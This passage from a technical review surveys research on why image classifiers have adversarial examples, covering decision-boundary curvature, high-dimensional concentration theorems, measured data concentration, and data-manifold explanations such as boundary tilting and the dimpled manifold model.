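They measured how the boundary bends by computing its principal curvatures, 3,071 numbers per boundary point that describe the bending along perpendicular directions within the boundary. A positive curvature means that the boundary wraps around the image, and a negative one means that it bends away. They used networks with smooth units because a ReLU network's boundary consists of flat pieces joined at creases. The boundary bent both ways at every point, and the bending was stronger within the space of adversarial directions than within a space of random ones. In ordinary networks, the average curvature was usually negative.

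Some of this tilt towards negative values may come from looking at the nearest boundary points. There, the boundary can bend away from the image with any sharpness, but it cannot curve around the image more tightly than a sphere centred on the image, because another boundary point would then be nearer.

Fawzi and colleagues reported the same tendency towards negative curvature in 2017, with most curvatures close to zero. Paiton and colleagues question the formulas used for such earlier measurements. On a ten-dimensional sphere of radius 1, where every curvature should be 1, a formula from Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 thesis was off by about 150 on average. A formula from Poole and colleagues (2016) was off by 0.1 on average, as one would get from nine correct values and one spurious zero. In 3,072 dimensions, a single spurious zero would hardly matter. If the software for the 2017 measurements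 used the thesis formula, the sizes of the reported curvatures are doubtful, but the new measurements agree with their signs.

Adversarial training moved the boundary away from the images as well as flattening it. In the ordinary ResNet-50, 98 of the 100 images had an error within 0.25, compared with 12 after adversarial training. Adversarial training also increased the variety of wrong classes near an image for eight of the ten classes in the ResNet-50, but for only six in the WideResNet. Test accuracy and the choice between the two designs made much less difference.

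Other geometric properties do vary with accuracy. In *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) estimated the total surface area of a network's decision boundary. They drew random points and measured the share that the fast gradient sign method found to be within a small distance of the boundary. Among convolutional networks trained on three datasets of small images, the more accurate ones had less boundary area, but fully connected networks showed no such stable pattern. A boundary with less area isn't necessarily farther from the images, since a single flat plane has very little area and can still pass close to every image.

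In Paiton and colleagues' search, each direction depends on the ones before it, and the search may miss a shorter change, so all the distances are upper bounds. The two designs are closely related, and the images are small. The results were also less striking on MNIST, where the search found fewer than 30 directions for over 95% of the digits. At an l2 length of 2, moving along the first direction changed the answer for nearly all the digits, but moving along the fifth changed it for only about 15%, so the distance grew much faster from one direction to the next than on CIFAR-10.

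No comparable search exists for large photographs, but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how much more an attacker must change an image to reach a chosen wrong class than to reach the nearest one. For food photographs 400 pixels a side, the mean squared change was 2.6 times as large on average, which makes the change about 1.6 times as long. At 64 pixels a side, the change was 1.9 times as long. So in larger pictures, the boundaries with different wrong classes lie at more similar distances from the image.

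### Pockets and spikes

These measurements contradict the main part of Szegedy and colleagues' guess, that adversarial examples sit in tiny, scattered pockets. Around CIFAR-10 images, the boundary stays close along dozens of perpendicular directions and, for the most part, between them. Paiton and colleagues' search finds only where the misclassified region begins, so by itself it cannot show how far the region extends. But Tramèr and colleagues' random mixtures were nearly always misclassified, and Fawzi and colleagues' paths joined adversarial images to ordinary images with the same label. A few isolated pockets could still exist.

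Szegedy and colleagues were right that random sampling rarely finds these errors. A random change in the 3,072-dimensional image space has only about √(50/3,072), or 13%, of its length in those 50 dimensions. The misclassified regions can be broad in 50 directions and still fill a tiny share of the space around an image.

The boundary around an image is closer to a long ridge than to the sharp spikes, reaching towards the images, that Yu and colleagues (2019) proposed. Fawzi and colleagues found it almost flat in most of the thousands of directions around an image. It bends sharply away from the image in only a few, whereas at the tip of a sharp spike it would do so in nearly every direction. Paiton and colleagues also consider the spikes refuted, because a spike would leave the boundary far away between the axes, and they found this only occasionally.

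## Does high dimension make nearby errors unavoidable?

All these measurements come from particular trained networks, and a better network might keep its boundary farther from the images. Several theorems from 2018 seem to rule this out for some kinds of data. If the inputs fill a high-dimensional space evenly enough, every classifier with a small but fixed error rate has an error close to nearly every input. If photographs were distributed this way, an ordinary test error of 1% would be enough to explain adversarial examples.

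### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, devised a task simple enough to analyse completely. The data lie on two spheres in 500 dimensions, both centred on the origin, with radii 1 and 1.3. The classifier must identify which sphere a point lies on. Checking whether the point's distance from the origin exceeds 1.15 would solve the task perfectly. The true label of every data point is certain, and researchers can draw unlimited new points.

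Gilmer and colleagues trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million points. It made no errors on 10 million new random points from each sphere. They then searched for errors with PGD, rescaling the point after every step to keep it on its sphere. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, they found errors at an average l2 distance of 0.18. The two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. A typical point was therefore much closer to an error than to any other point in a large sample, even though random testing had found no errors.

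Two-dimensional slices show how the tests could miss errors. In a slice along two random directions, the network's boundary was close to the ideal circle midway between the spheres. In a slice along two directions that led to especially bad errors, the network misclassified the whole outer circle. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the search eventually found no errors in the trained networks, and with exactly 100 the average distance levelled off at about 0.7.

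### The spherical cap

Suppose a classifier gets 1% of the inner sphere wrong. The average distance from points on the sphere to the nearest error is greatest when the errors form a single round cap. This is an isoperimetric inequality, related to the fact that a circle has the shortest perimeter of all plane figures with the same area.

On an ordinary globe of radius 1, a cap with 1% of the surface begins at a height of 0.98 above the equator, and a point on the equator is 1.27 away from it. In n dimensions, the height of a random point is approximately normal with a standard deviation of 1/√n. A normal variable exceeds its mean by more than 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time, so the cap begins at a height of only 2.33/√n. Nearly all other points lie close to the equator, which puts them about 2.33/√n from the cap on average. For an error rate μ, the general bound is approximately

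average distance to the nearest error ≤ Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n.

At a 1% error rate, this gives 2.33/22.4 = 0.10 for n = 500 and 2.33/55.4 = 0.04 for n = 3,072, the dimension of CIFAR-10. Any other arrangement of the errors brings them closer.

Lowering the error rate raises the bound on the average distance to the nearest error only slowly. In 500 dimensions, the error rate has to fall from 1% to below two in a million to double the bound from 0.10 to 0.21. At one in ten million the bound is 0.23, which is consistent with the measured 0.18. Even at an error rate of 10⁻²⁰, too low for any random test to detect, the average distance stays below about 0.4, while two random points on the sphere are typically 1.4 apart.

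Gilmer and colleagues compared the bound with 60 trained networks of three designs, the largest an eight-layer ReLU network with 29 million parameters. They trained each design on sets ranging from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply. Whenever the error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance to an error was close to the largest the bound allows for that rate, so on this task only a lower error rate could have moved the errors much farther away.

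### Cubes, generators and general spaces

Photographs do not fill a sphere evenly, so other researchers looked for results that assume less. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, considered data in the cube of all valid pictures, where every value lies between 0 and 1. They assume that no class is too tightly packed. Let U be the highest density that a class reaches anywhere, divided by the density of data that fill the cube evenly. If the classifier assigns at most half of the cube to that class, then a random member of the class is either misclassified already or has a differently labelled point within l2 distance ε, with probability at least

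1 − U × e^(−πε²)/(2πε).

The theorem was first printed with 2π in the exponent, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues give the corrected form. For a class that fills the cube evenly, U is 1, and at ε = 1 the probability is at least 99.3%. The formula does not include the number of dimensions, but a change of length 1 becomes fainter as images get larger.

This theorem uses the prediction-change definition, so it applies even to a perfect classifier. It guarantees little in the l-infinity norm because a classifier can depend on a single input value. If it only checks whether that value exceeds 0.5, it splits a uniformly filled cube in half, but an l-infinity change of 8/255 can alter its answer for only about 6% of images.

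Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume instead that the data come from a smooth generative model. Such a model turns a latent vector of random normal numbers into a picture, and a small change to the vector changes the picture only a little. They derive upper limits on how robust any classifier of such pictures can be and prove that some small changes fool several classifiers at once.

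The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality suggests why limits of this sort exist. If a classifier gets 1% of the generated pictures wrong, at least half of all latent vectors lie within 2.33 of one that leads to an error. A latent vector of 100 numbers typically has length 10, so 2.33 is a modest step. If a latent step of length 1 moves the picture by at most L, then at least half of the generated pictures lie within 2.33L of an error. The strength of the limit therefore depends on L, and the limit applies only to pictures that the model can generate.

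Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody proved a more general version in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018). They require only that the data be concentrated, meaning that any set holding a fixed share of the probability, such as 1%, lies close to almost all the rest. If a classifier has a constant error rate, its errors form such a set, so almost every input lies close to an error and the classifier cannot be robust. Examples of concentrated data include spheres, Gaussian data, the unit cube and strings of random bits, with distance measured in flipped bits. It is difficult to find out whether real data are concentrated. The theorem does not apply to a perfect classifier, because it counts only wrong answers and a perfect classifier gives none.

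Other work applies isoperimetry to networks with random weights. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) uses an isoperimetric inequality for rotations to prove that various such networks have adversarial examples.

### Photographs occupy very little of the cube

The cube theorem guarantees nothing if a class is even slightly restricted in each dimension. Suppose the pictures in a CIFAR-10 class used only 90% of the range of each of their 3,072 values. The class would then fit in a box with 0.9³⁰⁷² of the cube's volume, or about 10⁻¹⁴¹, so U would be at least 10¹⁴⁰. At that density, the formula's lower bound on the probability is negative even for ε = 10, twenty times the usual budget.

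Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how much space image classes occupy in collections of seed, food and AI-generated pictures. For each class, they found the principal directions, ordered from most to least variation among the pictures, and computed the volume of the smallest box aligned with those directions that held every picture. For seed pictures, the geometric mean of the box's side lengths was about 0.45 at 32 pixels a side and about 0.05 at 96 pixels a side. It also shrank as resolution increased for the food and AI-generated pictures.

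A box with sides of 0.45 in 3,072 dimensions is so small that the cube theorem gives an informative bound only for changes longer than about 28, half the distance between an all-black and an all-white picture. The exact volumes are uncertain. To have more pictures than dimensions, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues had to make at least 30,000 altered copies per class, which for the seeds came from 300 originals. The steep fall in volume with picture size may partly reflect this shortage of original pictures. But the bound fails by such a wide margin that a better volume estimate would hardly help.

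*Intrinsic Geometric Vulnerability of High-Dimensional Artificial Intelligence* (Bortolussi and Sanguinetti, 2018) argues informally for a similar view of the data. A deep network's boundary near a training picture can consist of thousands of pieces facing in different directions. If new pictures differed from training pictures at random in every direction, almost all would cross at least one piece, and the network would misclassify them. Since networks do classify new pictures well, the pictures must lie in a small part of the space.

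Pal, Sulam and Vidal proved in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is tightly packed, meaning that most of its probability lies in a volume that shrinks exponentially with the dimension. Packing alone does not guarantee a robust classifier. The classes must also be far apart, because two tightly packed classes can lie side by side.

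### Classifiers with nothing to find

Gilmer and colleagues also trained a network whose hidden units square their inputs. Its boundary on the spheres task is always an ellipsoid, which in suitably rotated coordinates z₁, …, z₅₀₀ has the equation

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1.

The network makes no errors exactly when every coefficient α lies between 1/1.3² = 0.59 and 1, because the ellipsoid then fits between the two spheres. With unlimited training points, all 500 coefficients ended up in this range, and the network had no adversarial examples.

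With a million training points, 325 of the 500 coefficients were outside the correct range, yet the estimated error rate was about 10⁻²⁰. For a typical point on the inner sphere, every z² is around 1/500, so the sum is close to the average coefficient, and coefficients that are too large offset others that are too small. The model misclassifies only points that lie unusually far along the badly fitted axes, and such points are extremely rare. Gilmer and colleagues also started from coefficients that were all correct and trained further. The average loss continued to fall, but the worst loss rose quickly, and after 1,000 steps they could find errors.

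High dimension therefore does not make errors on the spheres unavoidable, but it does make a tiny error rate as harmful as a large one. It also does not explain why training fails to bring the error rate to zero.

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) points out that people are an accurate and robust classifier of photographs. Their accuracy is partly a matter of definition, since people supply the labels, but their robustness is a real property of human vision, because a person shown a slightly altered photograph of a cat still sees a cat. The paper argues that the existence of such a classifier does not mean a network can learn one from the same amount of data, and that robust classification needs more data.

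The distances between classes also suggest that nearby errors are avoidable. Besides CIFAR-10 and MNIST, Yang and colleagues measured SVHN, which contains photographed house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which groups pictures from some of ImageNet's classes. The smallest l-infinity distance between training images with different labels was 0.094 in SVHN and 0.180 in Restricted ImageNet, 3 and 36 times the usual perturbation budgets. These figures exclude a few faulty examples. In SVHN, they removed three of the 73,257 images, two because they were copies of one picture with different labels and one because it was mostly noise. They also cite calculations of a lower limit on any classifier's robust error on standard datasets, which was zero for typical budgets.

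A perfect classifier can exist when the classes are separated, but real networks make errors. If the distribution of CIFAR-10 images is concentrated, a network that misclassifies 5% of them might unavoidably have errors near most of the others. Whether these nearby errors are unavoidable depends on how close any set containing 5% of the images must come to the rest, which researchers can estimate.

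### How far apart can 5% of the pictures stay from the rest?

Gilmer and colleagues made a first attempt with MNIST. They took the direction in which the digits vary most and cut off the 1% of digits farthest along it. The average l2 distance from a digit to this region was 6.59. The average distance to the nearest error was only 1.3 for an ordinary convolutional network with a 0.7% error rate. It was about 5.0 for an adversarially trained network with a 1.4% error rate, although the true distance is probably shorter. Since a region containing 1% of the digits can be 6.59 away on average, no theorem about digits can show that a classifier with 1% error must have errors as close as 1.3.

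How close the region beyond a flat cut lies to the data depends heavily on the direction of the cut. When Gilmer and colleagues cut across a direction in which the digits hardly vary, the region beyond the cut contained only 0.01% of the digits but was on average 0.084 away from them. A sphere is equally wide in every direction, so on the spheres task all flat cuts that remove the same fraction of the sphere are equally close to the data on average.

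In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into a general method. They looked for a set that contains at least a chosen share of the pictures, such as 5%, and has as few other pictures as possible within ε of it. They could not search every possible set, so for l-infinity changes they covered dense clusters of pictures with a limited number of boxes and treated everything outside the boxes as the error set. They fitted the boxes on training pictures, then used separate test pictures to count how many fell in the error set or within ε of it. They proved that the estimate approaches the true value as the numbers of boxes and pictures grow together, if the search finds the best boxes.

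Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, used a single flat cut instead. The distance from a picture to a flat cut has an exact formula, and their search tries cuts based on the directions in which the pictures vary most. They tested the method on artificial Gaussian data with 784 dimensions. In theory, if sets holding half of this data are extended by one standard deviation in every coordinate, the one that grows least will hold 84.13%. Their method estimated 84.18%, while every set found by the method with boxes grew to cover all the data.

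The table shows the share of test pictures inside the best error set, followed by the share within the l-infinity budget of it.

| Data | Budget | Mahloujifar and colleagues (boxes) | Prescott and colleagues (flat cut) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1.15%, then 7.24% | 1.25%, then 1.75% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.3 | 6.13%, then 17.46% | 5.24%, then 8.01% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 8.83%, then 10.17% | 5.23%, then 5.56% |
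| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 5.94%, then 18.13% | 5.22%, then 6.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 5.28%, then 28.83% | 5.19%, then 7.34% |

A classifier whose errors formed the flat cut in the fourth row would get 5.2% of CIFAR-10 pictures wrong and have a robust accuracy of almost 94% at the usual budget. For example, if a classifier erred only on the brightest 5% of pictures, a change of eight grey levels could push a picture into that group only if it was already nearly bright enough.

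Trained networks fall well short of this. Mahloujifar and colleagues compared their sets with an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that got 12.7% of ordinary pictures and 53% of attacked ones wrong. Their best set contained slightly more of the ordinary pictures (14.2%), but only 29% were in it or close enough for an attack to move them into it. On MNIST the gap was much smaller, 10.7% for the network and 8.3% for the set, and the network seemed near the limit at the time. The flat cuts later showed that the limit was far lower.

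Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration is not an important cause of the vulnerability of existing classifiers on these datasets. For the l-infinity norm the evidence is strong, because one error set that stays far from most pictures disproves the claim that all such sets must come close to them. The l2 evidence supports the same conclusion. Mahloujifar and colleagues found a set containing 5.14% of CIFAR-10 pictures that, when expanded by an l2 distance of 0.49, contained only 5.83%. But these error sets are hypothetical, and neither paper shows that a network could learn to classify everything outside them correctly.

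### Do larger pictures bring errors closer?

The datasets whose concentration has been measured all consist of small pictures, and high dimension might matter more in large ones. Shafahi and colleagues studied what happens when each MNIST pixel becomes a b × b block of identical pixels. They proved that the l2 change needed to fool every possible classifier grows by a factor of exactly b. The picture's l2 norm grows by the same factor, so adding dimensions in this way doesn't change the limit on robustness relative to that norm. Ordinary networks still became easier to fool on the enlarged digits, but for adversarially trained networks the necessary l2 change roughly doubled each time the side of the picture doubled.

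Shafahi and colleagues also compared digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels (3,136 values) with CIFAR-10 photographs (3,072 values). The CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. They attribute this to the greater variety of the photographs, which lowers U and so tightens the theoretical limit. The comparison cannot establish that variety is the cause, because photographs are also harder to classify than digits and the networks may have learned them less well.

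Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues varied the size of the pictures while keeping their content fixed and using real detail. They tested 192 networks, including undefended ones, adversarially trained ones, and ones whose input was first JPEG-compressed or denoised. The mean squared change per value fell as the pictures grew, but the total l2 length of the change needed to fool the most robust network on 90% of correctly classified pictures rose. Between 64 and 400 pixels a side, it increased from about 2.0 to 5.2 on the food photographs, from 2.9 to 4.5 on the seeds and from 0.9 to 1.2 on the AI-generated pictures.

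If the larger pictures were just enlarged copies, the perturbation needed to change an equally good classifier's answer would have grown 6.25 times in length, as the side of the picture did. It grew between 1.3 and 2.6 times. The boundary was therefore farther away in absolute terms but closer relative to the size of the picture, and this relative distance determines how visible the change is.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also extended the cube theorem to changes that target a chosen wrong class, assuming that the classifier gives every class at least a fixed share of the cube. Targeting a class requires an extra l2 length that does not depend on the number of pixels and is about 1.04 for 30 equally large regions. The l2 length of a fixed change per value grows with the size of the picture, so the extra length eventually becomes negligible by comparison.

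In the experiments, a targeted change to a seed picture was on average about 1.95 times as long as an untargeted one at 64 pixels a side and 1.5 times as long at 400. The ratio also fell steadily for food photographs, but for AI-generated pictures it fell from 1.9 to 1.5 and then rose to 2.0. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suspect that numerical fluctuations caused the rise, because the changes at the largest size are minute. Even where the trend matches the theorem, it supports the theorem only weakly, because the theorem requires classes that are not too tightly packed, and their own box measurements show that real classes are too tightly packed.

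As Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues acknowledge, these experiments cannot separate the effects of high-dimensional geometry, the distribution of real images, and network design. The curves would look the same whether they came from a limit on all classifiers or a weakness shared by the four architectures tested.

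## Does the boundary run close to the data in directions the data never use?

Training data constrain a network's outputs only in the tiny part of the input space that photographs occupy. Elsewhere the decision boundary can run anywhere, even right beside the photographs, without affecting test accuracy. Several researchers have proposed that most adversarial examples arise this way.

### Directions that lead off the data

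If you photograph a teapot as it turns on a turntable, each small colour photograph is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Only the angle changes, so the points all lie on a closed curve. If the lamp's brightness also varies, they lie on a two-dimensional surface. Mathematicians call a smooth curve or surface of any dimension a manifold. Researchers assume that natural data lie on or near one, which they call the data manifold. A manifold's codimension is the dimension of the whole space minus the dimension of the manifold. The teapot curve has codimension 3,071, because at each point one direction runs along the curve and 3,071 perpendicular directions lead off it.

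Nobody knows the exact dimension of the manifold of real photographs. Salvatore and colleagues estimated it for each class of CIFAR-10 in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the pictures along their principal directions:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

If m directions share all the variance equally, the ratio is m. For the CIFAR-10 classes it was about 10. An estimate based on the distances from each picture to its two nearest neighbours gave about 20. The figure for ImageNet classes was also roughly 20, in a space of 150,528 dimensions.

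These numbers are rough. The nearest-neighbour method underestimates the dimension unless the sample is enormous. The participation ratio can also be low when the data vary in every direction. For example, with a variance of 100 in ten directions and 0.1 in the remaining 3,062, the ratio is only 17. So an "off-manifold" direction is usually one in which photographs vary very little, rather than not at all.

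### Tilting a boundary at no cost

Tanay and Griffin, who rejected the linear explanation, offered boundary tilting in its place. Two data points are enough to show how it works. Put one class at (1, 0) and the other at (−1, 0), and classify by the sign of x₁ + kx₂. The second coordinate is always zero in the data, so the scores are 1 and −1 and the accuracy is perfect for every k. But the weights (1, k) have a Euclidean length of √(1 + k²), so the boundary's distance from each point is

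1/√(1 + k²).

With k = 0, the boundary is a vertical line at distance 1 from the point (1, 0). With k = 10, it is almost horizontal and only about 0.1 away. The nearest boundary point is then about (0.99, −0.10), so nearly all of the change is in the second coordinate, which doesn't vary across the data.

Tanay and Griffin measure this effect with an angle that they call adversarial strength. They reflect the average picture of one class in the boundary, as if in a mirror, and compare the reflection with the average pictures of both classes:

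strength = arctan(distance from the reflection to the other class's average / distance from the reflection to its own class's average).

If the reflection lands on the other class's average, the strength is zero and the boundary lies as far as possible from both averages. If the boundary passes through the midpoint between the averages, the strength is the angle between the classifier's weights and the line joining the averages. The distance from either average to the boundary is then half the distance between the averages times the cosine of this angle. In the example with k = 10, the angle is 84 degrees.

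A tilt reduces accuracy only slightly even if the data vary a little in the direction of the tilt. Tanay and Griffin calculated the effect for normally distributed data with a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees along the second direction changes only 0.2% of the answers, while the distance from a typical point to the boundary falls to about a sixth. By the same formula, tilting it to 89 degrees would change 1.8% of the answers and cut the distance to less than a fiftieth.

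The calculation shows that a tilted boundary can classify well, but not that training will produce one. Tanay and Griffin attributed the tilt to overfitting. They trained support vector machines, a type of linear classifier, with different amounts of regularisation, which penalises large weights. With very strong regularisation, the boundary was the one halfway between the class averages. With very weak regularisation, it tilted along low-variance directions to fit peculiarities of the training data. They accept that some tilt can be worthwhile, because a direction in which pictures hardly vary may still help to tell the classes apart. Tilt beyond what the most accurate classifier needs makes the classifier easier to fool without improving its accuracy, and proper regularisation avoids it. These results concern only linear classifiers, and even for those, Szegedy and colleagues had already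 found that extreme weight decay only about doubled the change needed to fool the classifier.

### The neighbourhood is much larger than the surface

One unused direction is enough for the boundary to tilt, but photographs leave thousands of directions unused. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) study how the number of unused directions affects robustness. They give each class its own manifold and consider every point within ε of it. For a curve in three dimensions, these points form a solid tube. A robust classifier must be correct throughout the tube, which has as many dimensions as the whole space even when the manifold has far fewer.

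Adversarial training checks the ε-balls around the training points, which cover very little of the ε-tube around the data manifold. A point at height ε directly above the manifold is more than ε from every training point, and so outside all the balls, unless it is exactly above a training point. In high codimension, most of the tube's volume lies near this outer edge, just as most of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies near its surface.

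Khoury and Hadfield-Menell worked out the cost for a flat square sheet. If ε is 1 and the sheet measures 20 by 20, a grid of 225 points puts every point of the sheet within 1 of a training point, whatever the dimension d of the surrounding space. Covering the tube around it takes at least

20² × d/(2π)

balls, which is about 190 in three dimensions and 196,000 in 3,072. For a ten-dimensional sheet with sides of length L in 3,072 dimensions, the minimum is about 3 × 10¹³ × L¹⁰.

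The guarantee requires this many points because it allows the learner to behave arbitrarily outside the balls. A learner with a suitable preference needs far fewer. For instance, a flat boundary halfway between two parallel sheets separates them perfectly. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training point, can be robust with exponentially fewer points than the ball-based learner. Because the classifier compares distances to both classes, its boundary tends to run between them.

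Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained ordinary networks to separate two concentric circles of radius 1 and 3, each sampled at 1,000 points. As they added dimensions that the circles did not use, the networks steadily became easier to fool. A nearest-neighbour classifier labelled almost all of the adversarial examples correctly. They also trained networks adversarially on two parallel sheets with ε = 1 and still found errors at smaller distances, and those distances shrank as the number of unused dimensions grew. Denser samples helped, but even with 6,498 points the networks were less robust than a nearest-neighbour classifier with 450. However, an attack designed for nearest-neighbour classifiers succeeded on MNIST, so they are not a general solution.

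Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also measured whether the adversarial changes pointed off the circles. The table gives the share of changes within 10 degrees of perpendicular to the circle. For comparison, the last column gives the calculated share for random directions.

| Codimension | Adversarial changes | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

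The networks clearly favoured off-manifold directions in low codimension, but the 93% in codimension 500 is not evidence of a preference, because almost every direction there is nearly perpendicular to the circle.

### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, proposed that training draws the boundary towards the data. They picture the images as points on a horizontal sheet in the middle of a cube, and the boundary as a second sheet that lies almost on top of the first. The boundary passes just below the images of one class and just above those of the other, whereas one might expect it to cut through the first sheet from top to bottom like a wall, with one class on each side.

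Training brings the boundary close to the data in two phases. A randomly placed boundary starts well above or below parts of the image sheet, and each correction of a misclassified image pulls it closer, until it lies along the sheet. It then develops shallow dimples that put each training image on its correct side. Shamir and colleagues compare this to bending sheet metal with many light hammer blows. If the scores change steeply in the vertical direction, shallow dimples are enough to give confident answers, which makes training easier, but a tiny vertical step is also enough to change the answer.

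The model includes three testable claims. Natural images lie near a manifold of much lower dimension than the input space, decision boundaries pass very close to that manifold, and the gradient of the network's confidence is large and roughly perpendicular to the manifold. Shamir and colleagues regarded the first two as established and tested the third.

They began with artificial data whose manifold they knew exactly, made by mapping random points from 128 dimensions into 3,072, and trained a network to separate two classes. For each adversarial step, they divided its total length by the length of its on-manifold part. A random step would give a ratio of about √(3,072/128) = 4.9. With two curved mappings the ratios were 33 and 18, so the steps were much closer to perpendicular to the manifold than random steps would be. With a linear mapping the ratio was 1.0001, so the steps stayed almost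 entirely within the data's subspace.

For real images, they had to estimate the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs it. They also ran attacks that could change an image only along the estimated manifold.

| Data | Dimension of estimated manifold | Total length / on-manifold length, adversarial change | Same ratio, random change | On-manifold distance to a changed answer / unrestricted distance |
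|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 of 784 | 3.7 | 7 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 of 3,072 | 5.6 | 4.9 | 6.2 |
| ImageNet | 3,584 of 150,528 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 5.7 |

A ratio of 5.5 means that the change makes an angle of about 80 degrees with the manifold. Attacks that had to leave the manifold needed to move only 1% to 3% farther than unrestricted ones, whereas on-manifold attacks needed to move several times farther and tended to change what the picture showed. For example, one turned a 7 into a 9 by drawing a loop at the top.

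The comparison with random changes weakens this evidence. The adversarial changes were more perpendicular than random ones only on CIFAR-10, and only slightly. On MNIST they were much less perpendicular, and Shamir and colleagues suggest this may be because a linear classifier can already separate the digits. The long on-manifold distances are not surprising either. Fawzi and colleagues' formula √(n/m) gives factors of 7, 4.9 and 6.5 for an attacker confined to the same number of random directions. Attacking within the estimated manifold of photographs is therefore about as hard as attacking within a random subspace of the same dimension.

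The autoencoder's estimate of the manifold is also coarse. For CIFAR-10, Shamir and colleagues report that its reconstructions lay 7.88 from the originals on average, while the adversarial changes had a length of about 0.3. (They also report a mean squared error of 0.0001, which would put the typical distance nearer 0.55, still longer than the adversarial changes.) An autoencoder whose errors are larger than the adversarial changes cannot locate the manifold precisely enough to settle whether those changes point away from it.

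They tested the two phases by tracking the average distance from 100 CIFAR-10 images to the boundary during training. The distance fell in the early epochs and then stayed roughly level, as the dimpled manifold model predicts. This is evidence that the boundary approaches the images, but it does not show whether the boundary forms dimples. Soon after the model appeared, Yannic Kilcher, who explains research papers on YouTube, disagreed with it in a June 2021 video and published code for his own replication, according to Let's Play Index's *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*.

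### Weights that training never touches

A steep slope off the manifold may be left over from the network's random starting weights, even if it doesn't make training easier. In MNIST, the corner pixels are black in every digit. A first-layer weight that multiplies a corner pixel always multiplies zero, so it has no effect on the training loss, and the loss gradient never changes it. If an attacker brightens that pixel, the network's response depends on the weight's random starting value.

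*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) turns this into a theorem for data that lie in any flat subspace. Write the network as

f(x) = u₁ReLU(w₁·x + b₁) + … + uₘReLU(wₘ·x + bₘ).

For one training input x, the gradient of the loss with respect to a weight vector wᵢ is a multiple of x. Each training step therefore adds a linear combination of training inputs to wᵢ. If all the inputs lie in a subspace, training changes wᵢ only within that subspace, and the part of wᵢ perpendicular to it keeps its random initial value.

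These leftover parts have zero dot product with every training input, so they affect neither the network's outputs on the training data nor what it learns within the subspace. But they contribute to the input gradient, which at x is the sum of uᵢwᵢ over the units active there. The perpendicular part of this gradient is a sum of random vectors that do not cancel completely.

For example, take standardised inputs with 3,072 values, data in a 128-dimensional subspace, and 1,000 hidden units. Let the first-layer weights start with a variance of 1/3,072, let each uᵢ be 1/√1,000 or its negative, and let half of the units be active. The perpendicular slope then has a length of about

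√(½ × 2,944/3,072) = 0.69.

If an input has a score of 2, a perpendicular change of length 2/0.69 ≈ 2.9 brings the score to about zero. A typical input has length √3,072 ≈ 55, so the change is about a twentieth as long as the input.

The paper identifies two changes to training that make the network more robust in these directions. One is to start from smaller weights. In the example, starting weights a tenth as large would make the perpendicular slope ten times gentler and the perpendicular distance ten times longer, provided training still reached a score of 2. The other is l2 regularisation, or weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. The perpendicular parts of the weights decay towards zero because the loss on the training data restores only the useful parts.

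Regularisation might also explain why Shamir and colleagues' networks stayed within the subspace when the mapping was linear, which otherwise seems to contradict the theorem. They report a weight decay of 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.02 for their low-dimensional artificial experiments. If they used the same settings here, the perpendicular weights would have shrunk by about 63% every 5,000 steps. Their MNIST network had a much weaker weight decay of 0.0001 and a learning rate of 0.01, which would have shrunk any perpendicular weights by only about 1% over its roughly 12,000 training steps. A network trained with weight decay can therefore keep nearly all of its random off-manifold response.

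The proof does not cover deep convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position in an image, or data on a curved manifold, which can bend into every dimension. A similar effect may still occur in both cases, and it is a plausible reason why copying pixels made Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' networks easier to attack.

If a network's off-manifold responses are largely arbitrary, the region it assigns to each class should extend in nearly every direction. Salvatore and colleagues measured these regions. They started from random noise, followed the gradient until the network gave a chosen class more than 90% probability, and computed the participation ratio of many images made this way. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the ratio was about 3,060 out of 3,072 dimensions, compared with about 10 for photographs of a class. For CLIP, it exceeded 135,000 out of 150,528, and it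 was just as high when the target caption was gibberish. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the more robust ones had lower ratios, down to about 250. Some of the generated images looked like a horse, a dog or a deer, but only in the lowest-dimensional classes of the most robust networks.

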